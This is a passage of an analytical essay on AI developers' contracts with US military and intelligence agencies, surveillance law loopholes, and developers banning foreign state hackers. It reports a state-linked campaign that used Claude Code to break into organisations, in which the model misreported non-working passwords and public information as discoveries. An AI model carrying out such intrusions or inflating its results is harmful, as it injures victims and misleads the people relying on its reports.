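### OpenAI's engineers and its "Mission Models"

The Intercept also obtained one contract for work on classified networks, which OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026. Under the contract, OpenAI's engineers help government staff install and use the model, and the Pentagon can send the engineers to "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

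One of those headquarters is Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. OpenAI says that its agreement excludes the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies, but Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency. Under the published wording, an OpenAI engineer could work beside military hackers without OpenAI serving an intelligence agency. No evidence has emerged that any engineer has done so.

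The Pentagon blacked out all of the contract's "System Oversight" section, which might show what OpenAI can check. Biddle found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI. That is weak evidence that the two companies have less oversight, because the Pentagon had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" concerns an earlier version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and the Pentagon did not mark any of the documents it released as drafts. A separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to version P00003. OpenAI says that the released text was a draft written before OpenAI had commented on it, and that the Pentagon then agreed to remove the phrase.

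Both accounts could be true if OpenAI signed a later version with the same number. The Justice Department's lawyer eventually said that The Intercept had the wrong version and promised to provide the right one, but gave no date. The Intercept isn't a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published the document and both denials.

OpenAI confirmed that the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse when it described the phrase as the department's proposal. What the Pentagon finally got is unknown, because it blacked out the entire passage under the same heading, about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", in the February 27 contract. The request was less unusual than it sounded, since Anthropic had openly advertised in 2025 that Claude Gov refused less. The important question is which refusals a developer removes, and neither company has published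 a list.

### Classified networks, and the other developers

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. DW listed seven companies that day: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. SpaceX was included because it had bought xAI in February. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), the department already used AI from OpenAI and SpaceX for military scenarios, and the agreements extended that use to everyday work.

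Much of that everyday work is on the second rung. The department offers the companies' products through an internal website, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its staff have adopted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The agreements are not public. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one company told reporters its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, but the article named neither the company nor the situations. It is unclear whether any company besides OpenAI has excluded the intelligence agencies.

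**Google** had prepared for such work by changing its principles. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it replaced these promises with a general commitment to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and said that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The change was smaller for espionage than it looked, because governments have never agreed on a norm against spying. Google could have argued that even the old wording allowed work for the NSA, and under the new wording it no longer needs to make that argument.

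An official told the *New York Times* that the Pentagon had recently installed a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. The CIA had already chosen Google in 2020, along with Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, to compete for cloud-computing work across the intelligence community. That contract shows that Google can host the agencies' data, but not which agencies use Gemini or what they use it for.

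**Microsoft** was the first of these companies to put a large language model on a top-secret network, as far as anyone has disclosed. In May 2024 it said it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so that one analyst's secrets could not turn up in another's answers. Microsoft described the model as a tool for analysis, which is on the third rung. The arrangement gave US spies access to OpenAI's technology almost two years before OpenAI signed its own contract for classified networks. Unless a developer also writes its limits into its contract with a cloud company, an agency can avoid them by buying the model there.

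**xAI** has the smallest public record of the four companies with July 2025 contracts. It launched the Grok for Government product line when it won its contract, and its model was on the department's classified networks before the May agreements. There is little other public evidence of what, if anything, it does for an intelligence agency.

**Meta** is not part of either set of contracts, but an agency may not need one to use its models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download a copy and run it privately. Its terms forbid using them for military purposes or espionage, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The military's work with generative AI then seemed to be mostly small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024). Meta has not said which agencies took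 up the offer, and it may not know, because an agency that runs Llama on its own computers sends Meta no record of its questions. Meta also cannot switch the copy off if it later changes its mind.

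## What does a ban on domestic surveillance rule out?

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will not support mass domestic surveillance. The promise rules out less than it seems to, because US law lets agencies collect, buy and search a lot of information about Americans without a warrant, and officials don't call most of this domestic surveillance.

### Americans' messages in foreign intelligence

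The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police who want to read a suspect's email must normally get a warrant by showing a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed after SHAMROCK, adapted this procedure to spying. Under its original provisions, the government must show the act's secret court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as an American working for Russian intelligence. Few people are targets of these individual orders. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 606 targets in 2025, including 49 US persons.

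Section 702, the legal authority behind PRISM, doesn't require a separate court order for each target. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the court to approve the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and the rules for collecting, keeping and searching it. Analysts then choose the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than the year before.

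In 2024 Congress required more companies to help, including almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A developer that stores its users' chats probably qualifies, so the government could order it to hand over a foreign target's chats regardless of its usage policy.

Suppose a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago. The agency obtains the cousin's messages too. This is called incidental collection, and the law allows it even when it is foreseeable. An analyst can later search the stored messages for the cousin's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. ODNI defends such searches, arguing that they collect nothing new. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, called them a "backdoor search loophole".

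The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses the leading case on the question. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for Agron Hasbajrami's messages without a warrant, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

The FBI used to run far more of these searches. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, lists 119,383 FBI searches for U.S. persons in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 U.S. person terms to search the contents of messages in 2025. FBI agents now need a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before each search, and they can search only data collected on the roughly 3 percent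 of targets relevant to an open national security investigation.

The same fact sheet puts the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.9 percent. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found 98.5 percent, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that read the board's report favourably. The board also worried that agents had become reluctant to run searches that the rules allow. The board's endorsement carries less weight than its 2014 report did, because President Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025.

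These counts have errors in both directions. When an FBI agent runs fifty searches as one batch and only one term belongs to an American, the FBI counts all fifty as searches for Americans. But some searches may not appear in the figures. The FBI had a filtering tool that let agents narrow a foreign target's messages to those involving a particular person, which amounts to a search for that person. The Justice Department shut it down in 2024. Citing press reports, the Brennan Center says the surveillance court found in March 2026 that the FBI was using a similar tool without following the search rules, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. If that is right, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete.

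The court's opinion could settle the matter, but it is still secret. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, told colleagues in June that the opinion described "serious abuses". The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat had asked the administration to publish it by mid-May, but the administration did not.

Language models will make searches harder to count. FISA defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve stored data. An analyst who asks a model to summarise everything in the Karachi target's mailbox never types the Chicago cousin's name, but the summary may describe what the cousin wrote. It is unclear whether that counts as a search for a U.S. person. The question becomes urgent if the government wants to use AI on both Section 702 material and purchased data, as the privacy group EPIC (2026) says it does.

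### The law lapsed, but collection continues

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The Trump administration wanted to renew it unchanged for 18 months, while members of both parties wanted to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Congress first extended the law by ten days, as CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026), but the two chambers couldn't agree on it, so they extended the law only to June 12.

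A compromise without a warrant requirement seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Democratic support then collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On June 5, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day.

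Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, despite the lapse, because the court had already approved a year of it in March and the transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

Supporters hope to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, predicts "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was still undecided in mid-November whether the bill would include the renewal. More than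 25 civil society groups oppose the plan. The government replies that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

The repeal also removed a protection for Americans, because the same part of FISA required a court order to target a U.S. person abroad. For new surveillance carried out overseas, an American in Paris now appears to depend on an older safeguard in an executive order, under which the Attorney General must find probable cause but no judge reviews the finding.

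### Spying without a court, and buying instead of spying

That order is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It covers most foreign intelligence collection outside FISA, chiefly abroad. Agencies follow procedures that the Attorney General approves, and a president can amend the order without Congress's approval. Unlike Section 702, the rules under the order allow bulk collection (collection without individual targets) for certain purposes.

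*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda and incidentally obtains data on millions of Americans. The agency may keep the data and later look up one of those Americans if it suspects that person of spying. ODNI's annual report gives no figure for how often agencies search for Americans in material collected under the order.

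An agency can also buy data it would otherwise have to intercept. Phone apps record their users' locations, and data brokers collect and resell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's past locations. But brokers sell the data willingly, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. Under rules it had set itself, the agency kept American phones' records separate and required special permission to search them.

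In early 2024 the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2026) said the FBI, two immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can buy sensitive information this way with "essentially no oversight".

*All Lawful Use* gives an example of what AI makes possible with such data. Software could already search a month's text messages for a dissident's name, but a language model can read every message and use hints in the text to give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Under current law, the government could request these scores if it had bought the messages.

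### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its contract with the Department of War on February 28, 2026. The contract allows the Department to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Any handling of private information in intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, the National Security Act of 1947, Executive Order 12333, and Department directives that require a "defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Department may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". It may use the model in domestic law enforcement only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws allow.

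The Department had to obey all of these laws anyway. The word "unconstrained" added almost nothing, because monitoring under any rule is constrained. *All Lawful Use*, which predates the amendment, found nothing in the published text to stop the Department from analysing purchased data about Americans.

OpenAI announced two additional sentences on March 2, after protests from employees and the public. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of those people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The new wording is much better than February's, mainly because the second sentence directly addresses purchased data, but critics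 still found loopholes in nearly every important term.

The word **"intentionally"** limits the ban to surveillance an agency aims at, not surveillance it merely foresees. Section 702 used the same word to forbid targeting Americans, and the agencies still obtained large numbers of Americans' messages incidentally. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, thought the new language was better but said the government could "drive a truck through" this word. Searching collected messages later for a named American is certainly deliberate, but the government can argue that it isn't surveillance, because ODNI treats a search as a review of information the government already has. The contract's published parts do not define surveillance, and FISA's definition of electronic surveillance doesn't cover the analysis of purchased records. Brad Carson,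 a former general counsel of the Army, suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might not cover a one-time query, since both words imply watching someone over time.

**"U.S. persons and nationals"** covers citizens, permanent residents and a few others, such as most people born in American Samoa. It leaves out foreign students, temporary workers and undocumented immigrants, even though they live in the United States and the Fourth Amendment protects many of them. Users on student visas might be surprised that a company's promise not to take part in "domestic surveillance" doesn't cover them. The word "domestic" may also exclude Americans abroad. The clause doesn't protect foreigners in other countries, a gap that matters most in dealings with allied states.

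The February text refers to **"private information"**. The Department's own intelligence rules count information as publicly available if the public can buy it, which suggests that information on sale may not be private, though few phone users would expect that. The March phrase "personal or identifiable information" is harder to get around. But brokers usually sell location records under a device's advertising number, without a name. The Department could call those records anonymous, although a model could often identify the owner from where the phone is at night.

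**"Consistent with applicable laws"** is the most important phrase, because one reading of it removes the ban. If it means only that the ban doesn't conflict with the law, the ban may prohibit things the law allows. But if it means that the ban covers only what is already illegal, the Department gave up nothing and may still lawfully buy Americans' data and search for their messages. Carson also noticed that the second sentence states what the Department "understands" instead of saying that the contract prohibits these uses.

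OpenAI has a good answer on this last point. Courts try not to read a contract so that some of its words are useless, and the mention of purchased data would be useless if the clause banned only what was already illegal. The Department would also find it awkward to tell a judge that it had not meant its own stated understanding. But a literal ban would stop the Department from using the model to help watch an American spy even with a court order. It is hard to believe the Department meant to give that up, so a judge might let the law narrow the clause somewhat. Only a few sentences of the contract have been published, and other parts could change what they mean, so it would be unwise to predict the result.

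### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI says it doesn't rely on the wording alone. Its cloud deployment, safety software and cleared staff are meant to let it check for itself whether the Department is respecting its limits, and update the classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses.

Running the model in the cloud helps OpenAI keep those controls, but it doesn't make surveillance harder, because an agency can analyse purchased records there too. The classifiers could be more useful, but whether they can stop a use that the Department considers lawful depends on contract terms that OpenAI has not published. Tillipman asked which provision would prevail in such a dispute. Cleared engineers might notice a suspicious project, though the national security lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that the Department would give them a meaningful role in sensitive work.

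OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today", so the Department couldn't gain new powers over the model by changing them. *All Lawful Use* replies that "applicable law" ordinarily means the law at the time of the act. The published text supports this reply because it gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons but none for Executive Order 12333 or the rules on intelligence.

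The events of June gave this question practical importance. In February the law required a court order to target an American abroad, but since the repeal it appears to require only the Attorney General's approval. Two Republican committee chairmen also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would not widen what the Department may do with the model if OpenAI is right about the date, but if its critics are right, the contract would permit more whenever the government acquired a new power.

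OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Tillipman said that government contractors usually can't do this, although the agreement may be an unusual type that allows it. A company that withdrew and then lost in court might have to pay heavy damages, so an ambiguous clause favours the government even before a court rules on it.

The exclusion of the NSA and the Department's other intelligence agencies may be the strongest limit, because it doesn't depend on an analyst's intent. But OpenAI reports only that the Department "affirmed" the exclusion, and hasn't published the wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it also covers intelligence staff elsewhere in the Department.

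### What Anthropic means by "mass"

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in February that buying Americans' records and analysing them with AI is legal only because Congress wrote the rules before anyone could do it on this scale. Because a promise to follow the law wouldn't prevent this, Anthropic wanted an exception that would apply even to lawful surveillance. That demand helped lead to its designation as a supply-chain risk.

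The argument about the law is sound, because lawmakers who allowed agencies to buy a few records did not decide that AI should compile a profile of everyone in the country. The best reply is that Congress knows agencies buy records, has debated bills to end the practice and has not passed them. Inaction by a divided Congress is weak evidence of consent, but the company would still be enforcing a rule that legislators have declined to adopt.

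The word "mass" in Anthropic's phrase could refer to collecting data on many people, searching all of it, or producing a profile of each person. According to *All Lawful Use*, the government uses the term only for large-scale searching, which it says it doesn't do, and calls the creation of the database "gathering". In 2013 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate under oath that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, although it held their phone records. Amodei is plainly concerned about the profiles, so his promise, in its ordinary sense, should cover them even if the agency already owned the data. But he has not said how many profiles would count as "mass". His wording leaves room for surveillance of individual suspects, while OpenAI's March clause, read literally, applies however few people are watched.

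### One building in a foreign city

In a hypothetical case, intelligence staff at a US military command suspect that a cultural centre in a foreign city is a front for a hostile spy service. A broker sells them six months of location records for 500,000 phones in the city, about 2,000 of which belong to Americans living, travelling or studying there. Of the 900 phones carried into the centre, 12 belong to Americans. The staff ask an AI model to profile every visitor.

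| Step | US law, as agencies read it | OpenAI's February text | OpenAI's March text | Anthropic's public line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the city's records | Allowed without a warrant | Allowed | Allowed, since the target is a foreign city | Allowed |
| List phones that entered the centre | Allowed for foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed, with Americans included incidentally | Allowed |
| Put names to the phones | Allowed, with special rules for known U.S. persons | Allowed under those rules | Doubtful once the staff know that an owner is American | Probably allowed |
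| Profile all 900 visitors | Allowed under the same rules | Allowed, since a purpose and rules constrain it | Disputed for the 12 Americans, allowed for everyone else | Probably allowed, as foreign surveillance |
| Follow the 12 Americans after they return home | Allowed without a warrant if the data is purchased and internal rules permit it | Allowed if it is not "unconstrained" | Forbidden, unless "applicable laws" narrow the ban | Unclear, since 12 people may not be "mass" |

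Most of the difficulty comes at the third and fourth steps. The Department's rules presume that a person outside the United States is not a U.S. person unless there is specific information to the contrary, so the staff can initially treat all 900 phones as foreign. The first contrary evidence may appear when the model links a phone's owner to an address in Ohio. If the staff then tell it to finish the profile, it is hard to say that they are not deliberately monitoring an American. They could answer that they are investigating the centre and would have profiled any visitor, and the word "intentionally" gives that answer some force. OpenAI's classifiers would not easily settle the dispute, because a request to analyse a list of device numbers in a foreign city looks like ordinary foreign intelligence work.

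The March amendment matters most at the last step. The staff have chosen particular Americans, bought more data about them and asked the model to track them, which is almost exactly what the second sentence describes. The February text would probably have allowed this. Anthropic's promise would clearly apply if the staff bought the records of a whole American city to find the 12 and asked the model to profile everyone who lives there.

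A stricter term would stop the work sooner. The contract that Anthropic was negotiating with the NSA reportedly barred its model from processing Americans' data. Under such a term, the staff would have to remove the 2,000 American phones before giving the list to the model. To identify those phones, they would have to examine Americans' data with another tool.

The result also depends on who the customer is. OpenAI's exclusion would keep the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency from using its model at any step, but it might not cover the command's staff. The published terms don't prevent those staff from sending the finished profiles to the NSA.

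## Can a developer block foreign spies and serve its own government's?

The largest American AI developers regularly publish reports on foreign spies they have removed from their services. OpenAI and Microsoft began in February 2024, when they announced closing the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, a count that isn't limited to governments' hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent an AI model thousands of prompts to study known software flaws and check ways of exploiting them.

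The developers usually pass what they learn to other companies and to the authorities. A threat report is therefore also a service to the developer's own government, though of the least involved kind.

Most of these bans respond to something the user did, but in September 2025 Anthropic added a rule that depends only on ownership. It already refused customers in China, but some Chinese groups were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The new terms exclude any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, as The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported. An executive said Anthropic wanted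 to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its models, and put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025)).

The ownership rule is easy to apply but crude. It excludes a toy exporter in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner but admits a company in which a Chinese state fund holds 49 percent. The rule's purpose also goes beyond espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted to keep an American adversary from advancing in AI.

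### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. They included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities.

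Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude also made mistakes, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

Outsiders doubted both the attribution and the degree of automation. Anthropic's report contains no technical evidence that the Chinese state was responsible, and a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and groups, attributes the campaign more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at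 the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 percent figure hard to accept. She told Live Science, in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, that the operation looked like "a hybrid model", in which people supervised the critical decisions. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected a marketing motive.

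Anthropic has an interest in advertising what its model can do. But Mitrokotsa's description is close to Anthropic's own, since the company also said that people made the critical decisions. The wider doubt about what AI can do alone has not lasted. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google described an attack framework that exploited flaws without any human input. The framework worked against owners who had not installed the existing fixes for those flaws. The evidence that the Chinese state was responsible is still largely Anthropic's own statement.

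### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The most serious espionage case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. He or his colleagues stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a government body in North Africa. They also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which exposed ordinary guests as well as the Ukrainian officials and drone makers they were looking for.

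A separate group in China's Hunan province, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers used to have over lone criminals.

Several cases involved monitoring people more than stealing secrets. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. Another user, whom Anthropic tentatively identified as a contractor for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. He looked for people who had money troubles or whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could pressure them.

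Anthropic also banned users who worked for governments that are not American adversaries. One account belonged to a consultant building a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, and the consultant had that requirement removed from the part of the system that writes dossiers. Another account, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake social media profiles and compiled files on members of the European Parliament. A third apparently belonged to an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells surveillance tools.

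These cases show that Anthropic doesn't only ban US adversaries. But all three users were ordinary customers breaking the published terms, so the bans don't show what Anthropic would do if the Emirati government asked for a contract with its own exception for government use.

### The same act, banned or sold

In 2026 Anthropic banned Russians who were using Claude to steal diplomats' email. That same year the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for ways into Russian networks. Anthropic also banned an Iran-linked user who had compiled handbooks on the positions of American warships from public information. In 2024 it had offered American agencies several services, including analysis of foreign military movements. The technical work in each pair is much the same, but Anthropic treats it as abuse or as national security depending on who is doing it.

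A developer can consistently serve its own government's spies and block foreign ones if it has a rule that explains the difference, and if it would still accept that rule when it went against its own government. A locksmith, for example, may open a door for police officers with a warrant and refuse to open it for a burglar, as long as he would also refuse police officers who came without a warrant.

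A developer needs much less justification to ban foreign spies than to serve its own government's. A developer that refused to help any intelligence agency would still ban the Russian operator. So the charge of inconsistency challenges the developer's sales to its own government, but is no reason to let foreign spies back in.

### Six rules and one break-in

Suppose the government of a small island state is deciding whether to let a foreign navy use its main port. The NSA, Britain's GCHQ, India's foreign intelligence service and China's Ministry of State Security each ask an American developer to help them break into the island's phone company and read the ministers' messages.

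Intelligence agencies break into foreign phone companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, the Belgian phone company. In 2024 American officials accused Chinese hackers of breaking into several American phone networks and obtaining communications of people in government and politics.

| Rule the developer follows | United States (home) | Britain (ally) | India (non-aligned democracy) | China (adversary) |
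|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home jurisdiction: serve only the government whose law binds the company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alliance: serve home and its allies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Democratic accountability: serve governments that voters can remove | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Target: officials only, never dissidents or the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method: no break-ins | No | No | No | No |
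| Oversight: independent approval before the operation | Doubtful, since no judge approves it | Yes, since a judicial commissioner must normally approve it | No | No |

**Home jurisdiction** is the simplest rule, and laws that restrict serving foreign agencies may settle part of the matter for an American company anyway. The rule is honest because the company admits that it is taking sides. But it includes no judgement about the spying itself, and any company in any country could adopt the same rule. It is also less clear for a multinational such as Google DeepMind, whose main laboratory is in London and whose parent company is in California.

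Under an **alliance** test, a developer can help its country's defence allies. But the company's ethics then depend on diplomacy, since a change of government can end an alliance without changing how either country's agencies behave. The test also doesn't settle what to do when allies spy on each other.

**Democratic accountability** is the rule closest to how the companies describe themselves. OpenAI writes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it advances its mission by building "democratic AI", and that the mission also requires it to disrupt attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to use AI to coerce critics or watch communities. A developer that adopts this rule has to decide which governments are democratic enough to serve. India holds competitive elections, but Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights,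 has called it "partly free" since 2021. A developer that refuses to serve India because of that rating should say how far the United States' rating would have to fall before it stopped serving the NSA.

The rule on **targets** permits all four requests, because ministers deciding on a naval base are ordinary targets of espionage. It would forbid much of what Chinese and Iranian users did in 2026, such as profiling exiles and religious leaders. In the Russian case, it would forbid exposing hotel guests but allow spying on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, who are also ordinary targets. It therefore misses the main wrong, that Russia was spying to support an invasion. A developer can condemn that only by judging the purpose as well, as Fabre does when she excludes spying for an unjust aggressor.

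The rule against **break-ins** is consistent because it applies to everyone. But as with the defence-only position, the developer must turn down even an operation that would give warning of an attack.

**Oversight** is the most awkward test for an American developer. If it insisted on independent approval beforehand, it could help British intelligence more easily than its own government's. When GCHQ, operating from Britain, hacks a phone company, it normally needs a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. The NSA would carry out the same operation under Executive Order 12333, and no judge would review it, although the congressional intelligence committees could ask about it.

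A developer can combine these rules, as Anthropic does in practice. It excludes certain regions, bans certain conduct everywhere, and makes exceptions for American agencies. These exceptions reintroduce the home jurisdiction rule, since Anthropic has not published a standard that another democracy's agency could meet to get the same terms.

### A Chinese developer in the same position

Chinese law gives the country's intelligence agencies broad power to demand help from companies. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the agencies demand "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention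 under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 22 directs the agencies to use science and technology to improve how they sort and analyse information, which language models can help them do.

The law also contains safeguards. Article 8 requires respect for human rights, Article 19 forbids agencies to exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets anyone report abuses. But no article lets a company contest a demand in court before complying. Murray Scot Tanner, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), called the duties "ill-defined and open-ended". The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* adds that the law makes clear the agencies support Communist Party rule, so investigators are unlikely to be sympathetic to complaints about abuses that serve the Party.

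There is less evidence that Chinese AI companies actually serve the intelligence agencies than one might expect from the law. According to Semafor, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that many companies were helping the Chinese army adopt AI. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had willingly supported military and intelligence operations. An anonymous accusation from a rival government is weak evidence about one company, but it is well established that private firms contract with the Chinese government, as the American charges against i-Soon's employees illustrate. Anthropic also found with medium confidence that a contractor with government clients had used Claude to write briefings on dissidents.

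Imagine that a Chinese developer wants to justify helping the Ministry of State Security read the island ministers' messages. Many of the American arguments work just as well for it:

- The operation is lawful under the law of its own country.
- A private company should not substitute its own foreign policy for the government's.
- The other side is already spying, and Chinese networks are among the reported targets of the NSA's experiments with Mythos.
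- If it refused, a competitor would do the work.
- International law, on Lubin's account, gives every state the same liberty to spy.

Anthropic justified its ownership rule by arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. American law can also force a developer to hand over a foreign target's chats under Section 702, so a cautious company in Shanghai or Berlin could exclude American suppliers on the same principle. The Chinese powers are broader, however. Articles 7 and 14 cover any assistance the agencies think necessary, whereas Section 702 reaches only foreign targets' communications, and a company can challenge an order in court.

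The legal pressure gives the Chinese developer an excuse that its American counterpart lacks. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, a helper who acts under compulsion bears less blame, so a Chinese engineer who cooperates because refusal could mean detention is less responsible for that choice than an American who volunteers for the same kind of work. This excuse fails if the engineer's company sought the contract, which the law encourages by promising rewards for important contributions.

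The Chinese developer can't use the argument from accountability. Chinese voters cannot remove the government, and Chinese newspapers and courts cannot expose its agencies the way American ones eventually exposed SHAMROCK. A Chinese company also couldn't safely do what Anthropic did in 2026, when it publicly refused its own government's terms and then won one of its court cases.

### Can a developer favour its own side?

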